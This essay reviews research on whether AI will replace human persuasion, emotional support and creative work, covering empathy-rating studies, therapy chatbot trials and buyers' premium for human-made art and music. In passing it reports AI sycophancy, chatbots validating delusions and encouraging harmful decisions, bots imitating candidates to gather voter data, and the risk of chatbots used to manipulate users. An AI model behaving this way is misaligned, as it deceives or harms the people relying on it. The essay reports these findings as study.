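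People who write appeals are more exposed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), participants divided donations among six appeals, and those written by AI received 52.7 percent of the money. This lead is narrow, much smaller than AI's lead over the canvassers, perhaps because a fixed appeal cannot respond to a reader's doubts. But AI drafts cost almost nothing, so they only have to be equally good to reduce the need for writers. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes campaigns using AI to assist or replace the staff who personalise emails and text people for donations. One group that supports progressive campaigns claims to have cut its drafting time for such messages by a third.

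Campaigns can use AI conversations to gather information about voters as well as to win votes. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that bots imitating candidates record what each voter wants while talking to thousands of people at once. Canvassers have long noted voters' opinions too, but a campaign would need a great many of them to match this scale.

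### Relationships and negotiations

All the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. The researchers accept that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A sales manager who has supplied the same hospital for ten years knows its budget, has fixed past mistakes and will have to face the buyer again if a promise proves false.

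The Chinese loan data offer some evidence that early contact with a machine can damage a relationship. When people took over after AI had made the calls for the first five days, they recovered most of the shortfall within a month, but a gap of about 1 percent of the overdue payment remained a year later. These borrowers were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments. Bad calls by inexperienced people did not cause lasting harm of this kind.

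Negotiation differs from persuasion because both sides want something and can refuse to agree. A negotiator has to guess the other side's limits, hide their own and decide what to concede. They also need the authority to commit an employer to the result. In the experiments, participants gave up at most £1 by agreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues say that professional negotiators and experienced salespeople, whom they did not test, might do better than the groups they tested.

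Arranging to repay a debt involves some negotiation, and customers still seem to prefer people for it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares AI agents with expert human staff in five kinds of customer service. Customer satisfaction with AI was within about 10 points of the human score in four of them. In the fifth, where the agent offered instalment plans to people with overdue loans, it was 23.6 points below the human score.

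## Compassion

The third premise of the fear is that AI comforts people better than other people do. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people how empathetic short messages are. The results usually favour AI, but "empathy" covers several abilities, and a machine could have one without the others. People who had fallen behind on a loan were less satisfied with AI agents than with human staff, perhaps partly because they wanted sympathy as well as a repayment plan.

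### Kinds of empathy

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising what somebody feels, emotional empathy is feeling it too, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. A con artist may see how lonely a widow is and use her loneliness to rob her. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the other's distress without understanding it.

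A speaker can also express each part without feeling it, as when one of Dick's androids says it is shocked. Readers can judge only what a message expresses, so their ratings can't show whether anyone felt anything. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis asks people who say AI provides empathy to specify what they mean, such as signs of understanding or compassion.

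It is not obvious whether a patient pays for what a nurse feels or for what she does. A night nurse, for example, might have done the job for twenty years and no longer feel anything when a patient is frightened. She notices a man lying awake before an operation, sits down, asks what worries him most and tells him truthfully what will happen in the morning. Although she is thinking about her shopping the whole time, he falls asleep.

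Most people would say the patient received good care. The hospital pays the nurse to behave this way and cannot check what she feels. Sharing his fear might have made her worse at the job, since a nurse who felt every patient's terror would not last twenty years.

Wanting to help is different, because it has practical value. No job description lists every kindness a patient might need, so hospitals rely on nurses who want their patients to do well and will act on it when nobody is watching. A machine would need something else to make it reliable in situations that nobody planned for, such as good training and monitoring. (It would also need a body for much of a nurse's work.)

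The man might still mind if he found out what she had been thinking about. Some patients may want a person to care about them even if it makes no difference to their treatment.

### How people rate AI's replies

According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that AI had an advantage of d = 0.55 in short empathetic replies. The average AI reply scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the average human one. If the ratings follow similar bell curves, the average AI reply scored higher than about 71 percent of human replies, but a randomly chosen human reply would still score higher than a randomly chosen AI reply about 35 percent of the time.

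*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a nearly identical estimate of 0.54, based on 19 comparisons that all favoured AI. The two estimates probably draw on many of the same studies.

Some of these studies compared AI with professionals. In one by Ayers and colleagues, described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), medical professionals preferred AI's answers to doctors' in 78.6 percent of 585 cases. The doctors had been answering strangers on Reddit, where they had little reason to write at length. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with trained crisis responders, whose job is to comfort people. Readers still found AI more compassionate,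 even when they knew who had written what.

People do not always rate AI as more empathetic than clinicians. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025), 129 people rated discharge instructions for emergency eye patients, giving the clinicians' text 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's text 3.97. Most studies also provide little evidence about patients themselves. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025), a review of research in medicine, found that the raters were often medical students or people standing in for patients. They rated only written text, so a doctor's voice or manner could not raise the doctor's score.

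Festor and colleagues tested whether people like AI's replies only because they don't know the source. Participants read advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. People had written 50 of the texts and GPT-4 the other 50. The researchers told some participants that all the advice came from people, told others that it all came from AI, and told a third group nothing. The table shows the results for the correctly labelled texts.

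| Average rating out of 5 | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Recognises the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Shares the friend's feelings | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Wants to help | 3.96 | 4.13 |

AI's advice also scored higher for quality when the labels were false and when there were no labels. Shared feeling was the only measure on which AI had no advantage, and the small human lead there could be due to chance.

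However, 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the source. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but if nearly a third missed the label, others may have barely noticed it. A second experiment therefore repeated the label on every page with a picture of people or a robot. This time, 103 of 616 participants failed the recall check, and calling a text AI-generated lowered its quality rating by 0.31 points and its rating for shared feeling by 0.33. AI's texts still scored 0.59 points higher for quality than people's, so the wording affected quality ratings about twice as much as the label did.

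The researchers told GPT-4 to sound human and chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, so ordinary chatbot prose might do worse. Other researchers have found stronger reactions to labels. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-Generated Empathy* that AI's wording raises ratings, while knowing that an AI wrote the text lowers them. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were willing to wait much longer for a human reply, even though they could have had an AI one immediately.

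### A formula for comfort

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the text of comforting replies to find what readers like about them. They identified ten tactics that people use to comfort one another, including paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking questions and describing a similar experience. They first compared how three AI models and paid writers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts, then compared replies from three newer models with highly rated Reddit comments on 1,000 posts.

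They labelled each passage with a letter for its tactic, such as P for paraphrasing, V for validation and A for advice. A reply that paraphrases, validates, paraphrases again and then advises becomes PVPA. This let them describe AI's habits with a regular expression, a formula programmers use to find patterns in text. For example, [PV]+ matches any unbroken run of Ps and Vs, including V, PV and VPVP.

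A typical AI reply may open with an expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases what the person said, validates their feelings, gives advice and information tied to their situation, adds some encouragement and gives more advice. Someone who has lost a job might read that losing it after nine years must be a shock, that feeling ashamed is understandable, and that telling one friend today could help.

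This template fitted between 83 and 90 percent of each model's replies to the first set of posts and 40 percent of the paid writers' replies. The researchers had designed the template around those replies, so the second set of posts is a fairer test. In that set, the template fitted 60 to 83 percent of the newer models' replies and 6 percent of the Reddit comments. The paid writers' figure is higher than the Reddit commenters', which suggests that the template resembles what people learn when they study psychology.

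Reddit users described a similar experience of their own in 68 percent of their comments, which none of the AI models did in the first study. A person can truthfully write "my father died last year too", and a reader may find that more comforting than good advice.

In the Association for Psychological Science article, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, suggests that AI gets high ratings because a language model combines the ways huge numbers of people have comforted each other, and their individual clumsiness cancels out. Similarly, when hundreds of people guessed the weight of an animal at a livestock fair in 1906, their average was more accurate than most individual guesses.

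A formulaic reply is not necessarily a bad one. People are often grateful for condolence cards with printed messages. But the raters saw each reply in isolation, and a person who sees only one example can't tell that the replies are alike, as was also true of GPT-4's product ideas. Somebody who confides in a chatbot every evening may start to notice the pattern.

The more serious problem is that not every feeling deserves validation. A man who is furious with his wife for seeing her friends may feel better if a chatbot calls his anger understandable, but that may not help his wife. An empathy rating would reward this reply without accounting for its effect on her. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic, meaning they agree with users at the expense of the truth.

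### Choosing a listener

Outside experiments, people usually decide whom to talk to before they receive any comfort. Shi and colleagues studied this decision in three experiments with 1,951 people. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience, said what they expected from a human listener and an AI listener, and then chose one, at which point the first experiment ended.

In the other two experiments, the researchers assigned each participant a listener at random, regardless of what the participant had chosen. Participants exchanged text messages with their listener for five minutes, knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The human listeners were other participants. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

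Most participants chose the AI, 75.5 percent in the first experiment and 63.2 percent in the third. On average, participants expected a human to offer more support but also to judge them more. Those who chose a human did not expect a human to judge them more than the AI would. Those who chose the AI expected almost equal support from both and much less judgment from the AI.

Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their conversation higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who got a human. AI had no clear advantage among people who had chosen a human. Shi and colleagues used another AI model to check the conversations and found that the AI listeners were equally empathetic to both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received the messages.

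People who wanted a human listener rated the AI about as highly as the human and were slightly more satisfied with it, despite what the study's title might suggest. Matching people may be enough for an employer, as it was for the shops that used Javo to sell. But the human listeners were untrained strangers paid $3.40 for the whole session, so the experiments do not show that AI would match a counsellor or a close friend.

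After the conversations, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Talking to AI had this effect whether people had first chosen AI or a human.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that AI draws people in, but their participant numbers suggest that talking to a person changed preferences more. Among people who talked to AI, the share favouring it barely moved from about 68 percent. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. This comparison is rough because the researchers worded the two questions slightly differently, but it fits their finding that people found their human listener much less judgmental than they had expected. Some people may prefer AI partly because they overestimate how harshly a stranger would judge them.

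Preferences stated right after a conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

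| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People's preferences shifted towards AI when their conversations with ChatGPT were personal, but daily use alone was not enough to change them. People who could talk about anything they liked, the group closest to ordinary users, also moved towards AI, although the fall in their preference for humans was small enough to be due to chance. Even after a month of personal conversations, many more people would choose a human than AI.

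The study enrolled 2,539 people, but many dropped out or skipped too many sessions, so those who remained may have liked chatbots more than most people do. The researchers also asked people what they would do, but didn't check whether they talked less to their friends.

Wenger and colleagues found an apparently opposite result about choice. In their first three studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. Each time, they chose between a human and an AI reply, then rated the one they received. In the fourth study, they described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them.

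| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and the best of a group of online volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Paid strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows AI's lead on a combined score in the first study and on empathy in the others. People preferred to hear from a human but rated AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the human writers were more skilled. Their replies matched AI's on how authentic they seemed and how connected readers felt to the writer. Skilled people may therefore keep more of an advantage than the average ratings suggest.

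The two teams' results on choice are compatible if people care who the human is. Wenger and colleagues offered a single written reply, so nobody had to face the writer. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people expected a live conversation with a stranger, and most chose AI. But at the start of the month-long study, where "human" could mean a friend or a therapist, about four in five would choose a human. Neither team tested the choice between AI and a trained professional, which people face when looking for a counsellor.

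### Whether compassion needs someone who feels

Some critics think that AI's replies are not compassionate, however highly people rate them. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made an influential version of this argument in 2023, which Wenger and colleagues discuss. She argues that empathy takes effort, so when someone chooses to make that effort for you, it shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing to listen, because it can talk to thousands of other people at once. On this view, its words are not evidence that anyone cares, even if a friend would have said exactly the same thing.

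Other defenders stress feeling more than effort. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, whom Festor and colleagues cite, argue that a system without emotions cannot share a patient's emotions, and that improving its language would not change this. Molly Crockett of Princeton University distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. Desmond Ong, who studies AI empathy, points out that comforting someone builds a relationship in which each can later turn to the other for help, but a chatbot never needs help in return.

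The argument about effort is strong for friendship but weaker for paid work. A friend who listens all evening could have stayed at home, but a counsellor is paid to listen, so the client can't infer much from the time alone about how much the counsellor cares. Counsellors and nurses sometimes give more than their employers pay for, and clients notice, but most of the hours they give are not a sacrifice.

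Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), reply that what matters is whether AI's words help people feel understood and cared for, and they leave aside whether AI can have empathy. Human empathy also has faults, since people tire of it and give more of it to members of their own group. Readers care about characters they know are fictional, and Inzlicht and colleagues think people can likewise take comfort from a chatbot without believing that it feels anything. They insist that users should know they are talking to a machine, because comfort that depends on deception is manipulative.

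Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that people who get used to a listener that never tires may become impatient with friends who do. People may also let AI express concern on their behalf and lose the ability to do it themselves, and a company could use a trusted chatbot to manipulate its users. Inzlicht and colleagues mention the threat to jobs in caring professions too, so accepting their view of empathy makes the fear about emotional work more plausible.

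The experiments by Wenger and colleagues partly support each side. The more effort readers thought had gone into a reply, the more it made them feel heard, which fits Perry's argument. But they thought AI's replies had taken more effort than people's. Some may have judged the AI as though it were a person, and others may have taken a careful message as a sign of effort without thinking about how a machine wrote it.

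Perry could answer that these readers were wrong, and that a sign of effort is worthless if nobody made an effort, but the example of the nurse's patient shows why this doesn't settle the matter. He slept because of what she said, and would have slept just as well if she had cared. If he also wanted her to care, he didn't get everything he wanted, and measuring his sleep could not prove otherwise. The effect on jobs depends on how many people want real care enough to pay for it.

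### Trials of AI therapy

Clinical trials are better evidence of benefit to the recipient than ratings of messages, and they are less favourable to AI. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot, from Dartmouth College, as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave it to people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The trial had 210 participants and the treatment lasted a month, according to *The Digital Mirror* (2026).

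Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) reports that users also formed an alliance with Therabot, meaning a bond and a shared sense of purpose, comparable to the one patients form with human therapists. But people on a waiting list receive no treatment and know it. The trial therefore shows that Therabot can be better than waiting, which matters where therapists are scarce, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

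The average result across trials is smaller. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. Generative chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average user did better than about 58 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Under a stricter calculation, the result was also consistent with no effect. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a separate study in which access to a generative chatbot for a year did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

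Older chatbots did about as well. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) includes an analysis of 18 trials up to 2024, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Most of these chatbots presumably followed scripts, since the trials came before Therabot's results appeared. Yesil notes that generative chatbots come across as more empathetic than scripted ones. If so, the more empathetic wording has not clearly helped patients more, which is a reason not to treat high empathy ratings as evidence of successful therapy.

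AI may have more trouble with the techniques of therapy than with empathy. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot on the same scale as human therapists. The chatbot was giving cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It did very well on empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to individual users. Forecasters in the 2010s would probably have expected a machine to master the techniques but fail at warmth.

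Nobody knows how often AI therapy does harm. The trials in Yesil's summary reported little about safety. A review by Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and others, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), examined 119 papers and listed 22 kinds of harm to mental health from chatbots, but could not establish how common they are. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers have documented chatbots validating delusions and encouraging harmful decisions. Ong also worries that people, especially adolescents, will not learn to cope by themselves if they turn to AI whenever they are upset.

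Even a very rare failure could affect many people. If a chatbot held 10 million conversations a day and gave dangerous encouragement in one of every 100,000, that would be 100 times a day. Human therapists make harmful mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need to include their error rate and count the people who would otherwise have had no help.

Heinz imagines a more limited role for Therabot, helping patients through exercises they would otherwise do alone between sessions. A patient might use it while practising something that frightens them, such as riding a crowded bus. Like AI fundraisers that work with small donors, the chatbot would do work that human professionals mostly do not do now.

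AI can also take over part of a professional's work. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), healthcare professionals rated the empathy of written explanations about end-of-life care. The explanations had an estimated 43.0 percent chance of scoring 4 or more when physicians wrote them alone, 42.1 percent when AI wrote them alone, and 85.2 percent when physicians revised AI's drafts. A hospital that wanted the best explanations would therefore keep its physicians involved, although it might need less of their time if revising a draft is quicker than writing one.

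## Whether buyers want the work done by a person

The fourth premise, that buyers accept the machine's work in place of a person's, does not follow from the first three. Many people who rated AI's comforting messages higher still chose to hear from a human, and readers or shoppers may also want a person's work even when they can see that AI's is better.

The premium for human work is the extra that buyers pay or give up because a person did the work, regardless of its quality. Suppose a shop sells two identical prints, one labelled as a painter's and the other as AI's, and a customer would pay $60 for the painter's and $45 for the AI's. The premium is $15, but that may not keep the painter in business. Competition between sellers of AI prints will push their price towards what they cost to make, perhaps $1, and the customer will then pay at most $16 for the painter's print. A person can live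 off the premium only if it covers almost all the cost of their time.

### What buyers might be paying for

Some buyers pay more for a person's work because they expect it to be better. Strictly, this belief about quality isn't part of the premium for having a person do the work, and it would fade if AI's work were plainly better.

Buyers may also prefer a person's work for reasons that have little to do with quality. A listener may care that a singer wrote an album after a divorce, or admire the years of practice behind it. A collector may want something nobody else can have, and a customer may want the money to go to a person. These reasons could persist however much AI improves, but they influence a purchase only if buyers know, or think they know, who made the work.

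Buyers may also want somebody to answer for mistakes. That reason would survive too, but it only requires a person to take responsibility for the work, not to do all of it. An architect can sign off a drawing that AI produced, and a firm needs fewer architects to sign drawings than to make them. The essay *What will remain for people to do* separates people's taste for human work from "moral limits", which concern normative tasks. For example, people might insist on a human judge even if a machine sentenced people more consistently.

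### The same work with different labels

Researchers can measure the premium by changing only what they tell people about who made a work. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij pooled the results of such experiments. People who believed that AI had made a picture liked it slightly less and found moderately less meaning in it. The size of the effect varied with the viewers' age and the style of art, so De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to pictures. The experiments date from January 2017 to September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, so many came before AI images were common.

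People also find less meaning in music labelled as AI-made. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played 300 people one-minute piano pieces, half composed by humans and half by AI, and labelled them as human or AI independently of who had composed them. People imagined a story for 57 percent of the pieces labelled human and 50 percent of those labelled AI. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference. Wu and Holmes suspect that listeners hear less intention in music they attribute to a machine.

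It is less clear whether people rate work lower because AI made it or higher because a person did. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reported average liking among 178 participants of 2.87 for music labelled as AI-generated, 2.89 for music without a label and 3.15 for music labelled as a soundtrack. This suggests that an AI label makes almost no difference compared with no label, while announcing a human origin increases liking. But "soundtrack" also suggests a film and a budget, which may have raised the rating.

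How people choose also matters. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* reports two experiments, one in which 250 people rated pictures on a scale and one in which 102 people had to pick one of two. Only the forced choice clearly revealed a preference for human art. The premium for human work may therefore be larger in a gallery that shows both kinds together than in a playlist where songs play one at a time.

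These results all concern opinions, which people may not back with money. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction* with a small market for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others by itself. The 845 buyers named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. They then paid a randomly drawn price if it was below the amount they had named, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

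In the first round, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's. Amateur designers had expected the human games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. This suggests that people can quickly stop believing human work is better once they see what AI does.

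Across all the rounds, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The premium for human work was therefore 0.8 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers also did not pay more when they learned that the money would go to the human designer. The estimate is uncertain, and the true premium could still be about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the average offer for an amateur's game, so the experiment rules out a large premium for such games but not a modest one.

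One minute is too short to get attached to a designer, and the human designers in the study also used AI. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary mid-level creative jobs but are less sure about stars in music or books. They add that familiarity between a particular maker and customer might have more effect than a label.

Scarcity had a larger effect in an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated one by 21 percent. Bidders seem to have felt that AI could always make another. Better AI would not remove this premium, but the premium depends on limiting the number of sales.

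### What listeners say and what they play

Most people say they favour human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for it. Support falls as the question gets closer to a purchase. Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* reports that 54 percent would prefer a streaming subscription with only human-made music, but just 21 percent would pay more for one.

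Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88 percent of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). But within 60 seconds of listening, people rated the same AI song equally highly whether they thought AI or a person had made it. They were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the song, for example by sharing it, when they thought it was made by AI. Poe's explanation is that people like AI music but don't want others to know. If so, the premium for human-made music may be strongest for music that people use to show others who they are.

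In *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners in a 2024 experiment rated AI songs above human ones, but were less keen to hear a song again and less willing to pay for it once they learned it was AI-generated. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop, and the researchers found no penalty for electronic dance music in another experiment. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* likewise reports that an AI label lowered liking for classical pieces but not consistently for electronic ones. Genre can't fully explain these results, though, because Suqi Chia and colleagues found no penalty for pop songs, according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*.

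Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on actual listening. It surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries with the polling firm Ipsos, and 74 percent of the streaming users among them thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 percent brought at least one such track with them. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large library is not much, but many listeners are clearly wrong about what is in their playlists.

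AI so far accounts for a much larger share of the music supplied than of the music played. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026, says that Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of new uploads on the busiest days in June, but they account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays. Deezer estimated that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If 85 percent were still fake, real people listening to AI tracks would account for 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays on the service.

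This low share does not prove that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). AI acts have found audiences elsewhere. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and pictures all come from AI, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. That autumn, "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song under the name Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country download sales, and few listeners knew where it came from, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*. Those buyers paid for the song, though downloads are a small market, since streaming brings in most of the money from recorded music.

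Opposition to AI music may be growing. Luminate, an entertainment analytics company, found that net interest in AI music fell from −13 to −20 percent between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). But a wish to avoid AI music has little effect on sales if listeners cannot recognise it.

### When buyers cannot tell

In an earlier test by Deezer and Ipsos, 97 percent of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, thinks this result is less alarming than it sounds. Musical training does not help much. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played melodies to 71 musically trained people and found only a very small link between the actual composer, human or AI, and the one listeners guessed.

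Undisclosed AI work can therefore receive the premium meant for human work. In a test of 50 pictures run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, between a third and two fifths of participants chose an AI image as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. Chen and colleagues found this at every level of opinion about AI art, from the most hostile to the most favourable.

Suspicion then hurts honest sellers. If buyers would pay $15 extra for a human-made print but think AI made 40 percent of the prints sold as human-made, they will pay only about $9 extra for the label. A painter who has never used AI loses about $6 a print because other sellers lie about theirs.

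Reliable labels would limit this damage, and 80 percent of the people in Deezer's survey want them for both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Deezer has also promised a setting that hides fully AI-generated music from searches. But Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act lets a musician have AI write the lyrics or the backing without labelling it, as long as a person keeps final oversight of the whole process.

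### Chess, concerts and hand-made goods

Chess is the best evidence that a premium for human work can survive when machines are plainly better. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet Chess.com had 250 million members by early 2026. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23 million games against each other on the site on a single day in February, and that the final of the site's speed championship in London sold out. Fans want to watch a contest in which a person thinks under pressure and might blunder, and a machine's stronger moves do not give them that.

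Chess is a contest, and few other kinds of creative work are. A reader can enjoy a thriller without caring whether its author struggled. Chess also supports fewer careers than its popularity suggests. Most Chess.com members play for fun and earn nothing, while Magnus Carlsen earned $250,000 for winning one event in 2025, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Chess also has to catch cheats, because a game loses its appeal if one player is secretly copying a computer's moves.

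Concertgoers can see that a person is performing, so they do not need a label. Skidelsky (2024), in *The Enduring Appeal of Live Performance*, argues that at best the audience is part of the production, and that a tenor singing to an empty house would lack something a crowd supplies. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, although Edwin Votey invented a piano-playing machine in 1895.

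EIG, an American think tank, counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown faster, so there are only about half as many per head as in 1900. Both claims are right. Recordings did not end the demand for live music, but they eliminated whole categories of work, such as playing in the orchestras that accompanied silent films. AI differs from recording because it can produce a song without musicians.

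Hand-made goods have kept their appeal too. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* describes the "handmade effect", in which people value a product more if they think somebody made it with skill and care, even when a machine-made one works equally well. Even so, most people's furniture comes from factories.

At the top of the art market, the artist's name can be worth more than the object. EIG gives the example of a painting that sold for $2 million as a Picasso and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though the painting looked exactly right. A famous name can also sell AI art. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that an auction of AI art raised $728,784, including $277,200, or 38 percent, for a single piece by the well-known artist Refik Anadol. Collectors were apparently paying for Anadol's ideas and reputation, and did not require the work to be made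 by hand. Such buyers may keep famous artists in business without helping unknown ones.

### When the buyer is a firm

A company that needs a picture for a brochure or a slogan for a bus shelter has almost none of these reasons to prefer a person. The people who see the advertisement rarely know or ask who made it, and the illustrator's life story doesn't help the company sell anything. Stock pictures aren't scarce either, since anyone can license them. The company may want somebody to answer for legal mistakes, but one editor can do that for many pictures. It may also fear complaints from customers who find out that AI did the work.

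Conlon and Schwardmann's games are the closest experimental equivalent to the market for stock illustration and advertising copy, because the makers were anonymous and the buyers simply wanted something good. Those buyers showed no clear preference for human work. Customers also bought as readily from the sales chatbot Javo as from human associates, knowing that it was an AI. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for stock illustration and advertising copy, which give many illustrators and writers a steadier income than art does.

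Even for art by a famous artist, the premium for human work may protect only the person the audience can see. A singer could replace a sound engineer with AI and still keep their fans. In Deezer's survey, 54 percent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45 percent thought it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks.

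### Whether rising incomes would create enough of this work

Imas makes the most developed case for optimism. If AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, people will have more money left over, and they won't spend it all on more of the same things. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people can eat only so much. As food got cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into the industries that supplied them. Imas expects the next shift to be towards a "relational sector", where the person is part of what the customer buys, as with teachers, therapists, performers and waiters.

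Some evidence supports the idea that buyers want the work done by a person. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for eating out, entertainment and education. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, according to EIG.

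Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could be enough in theory. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services, and suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

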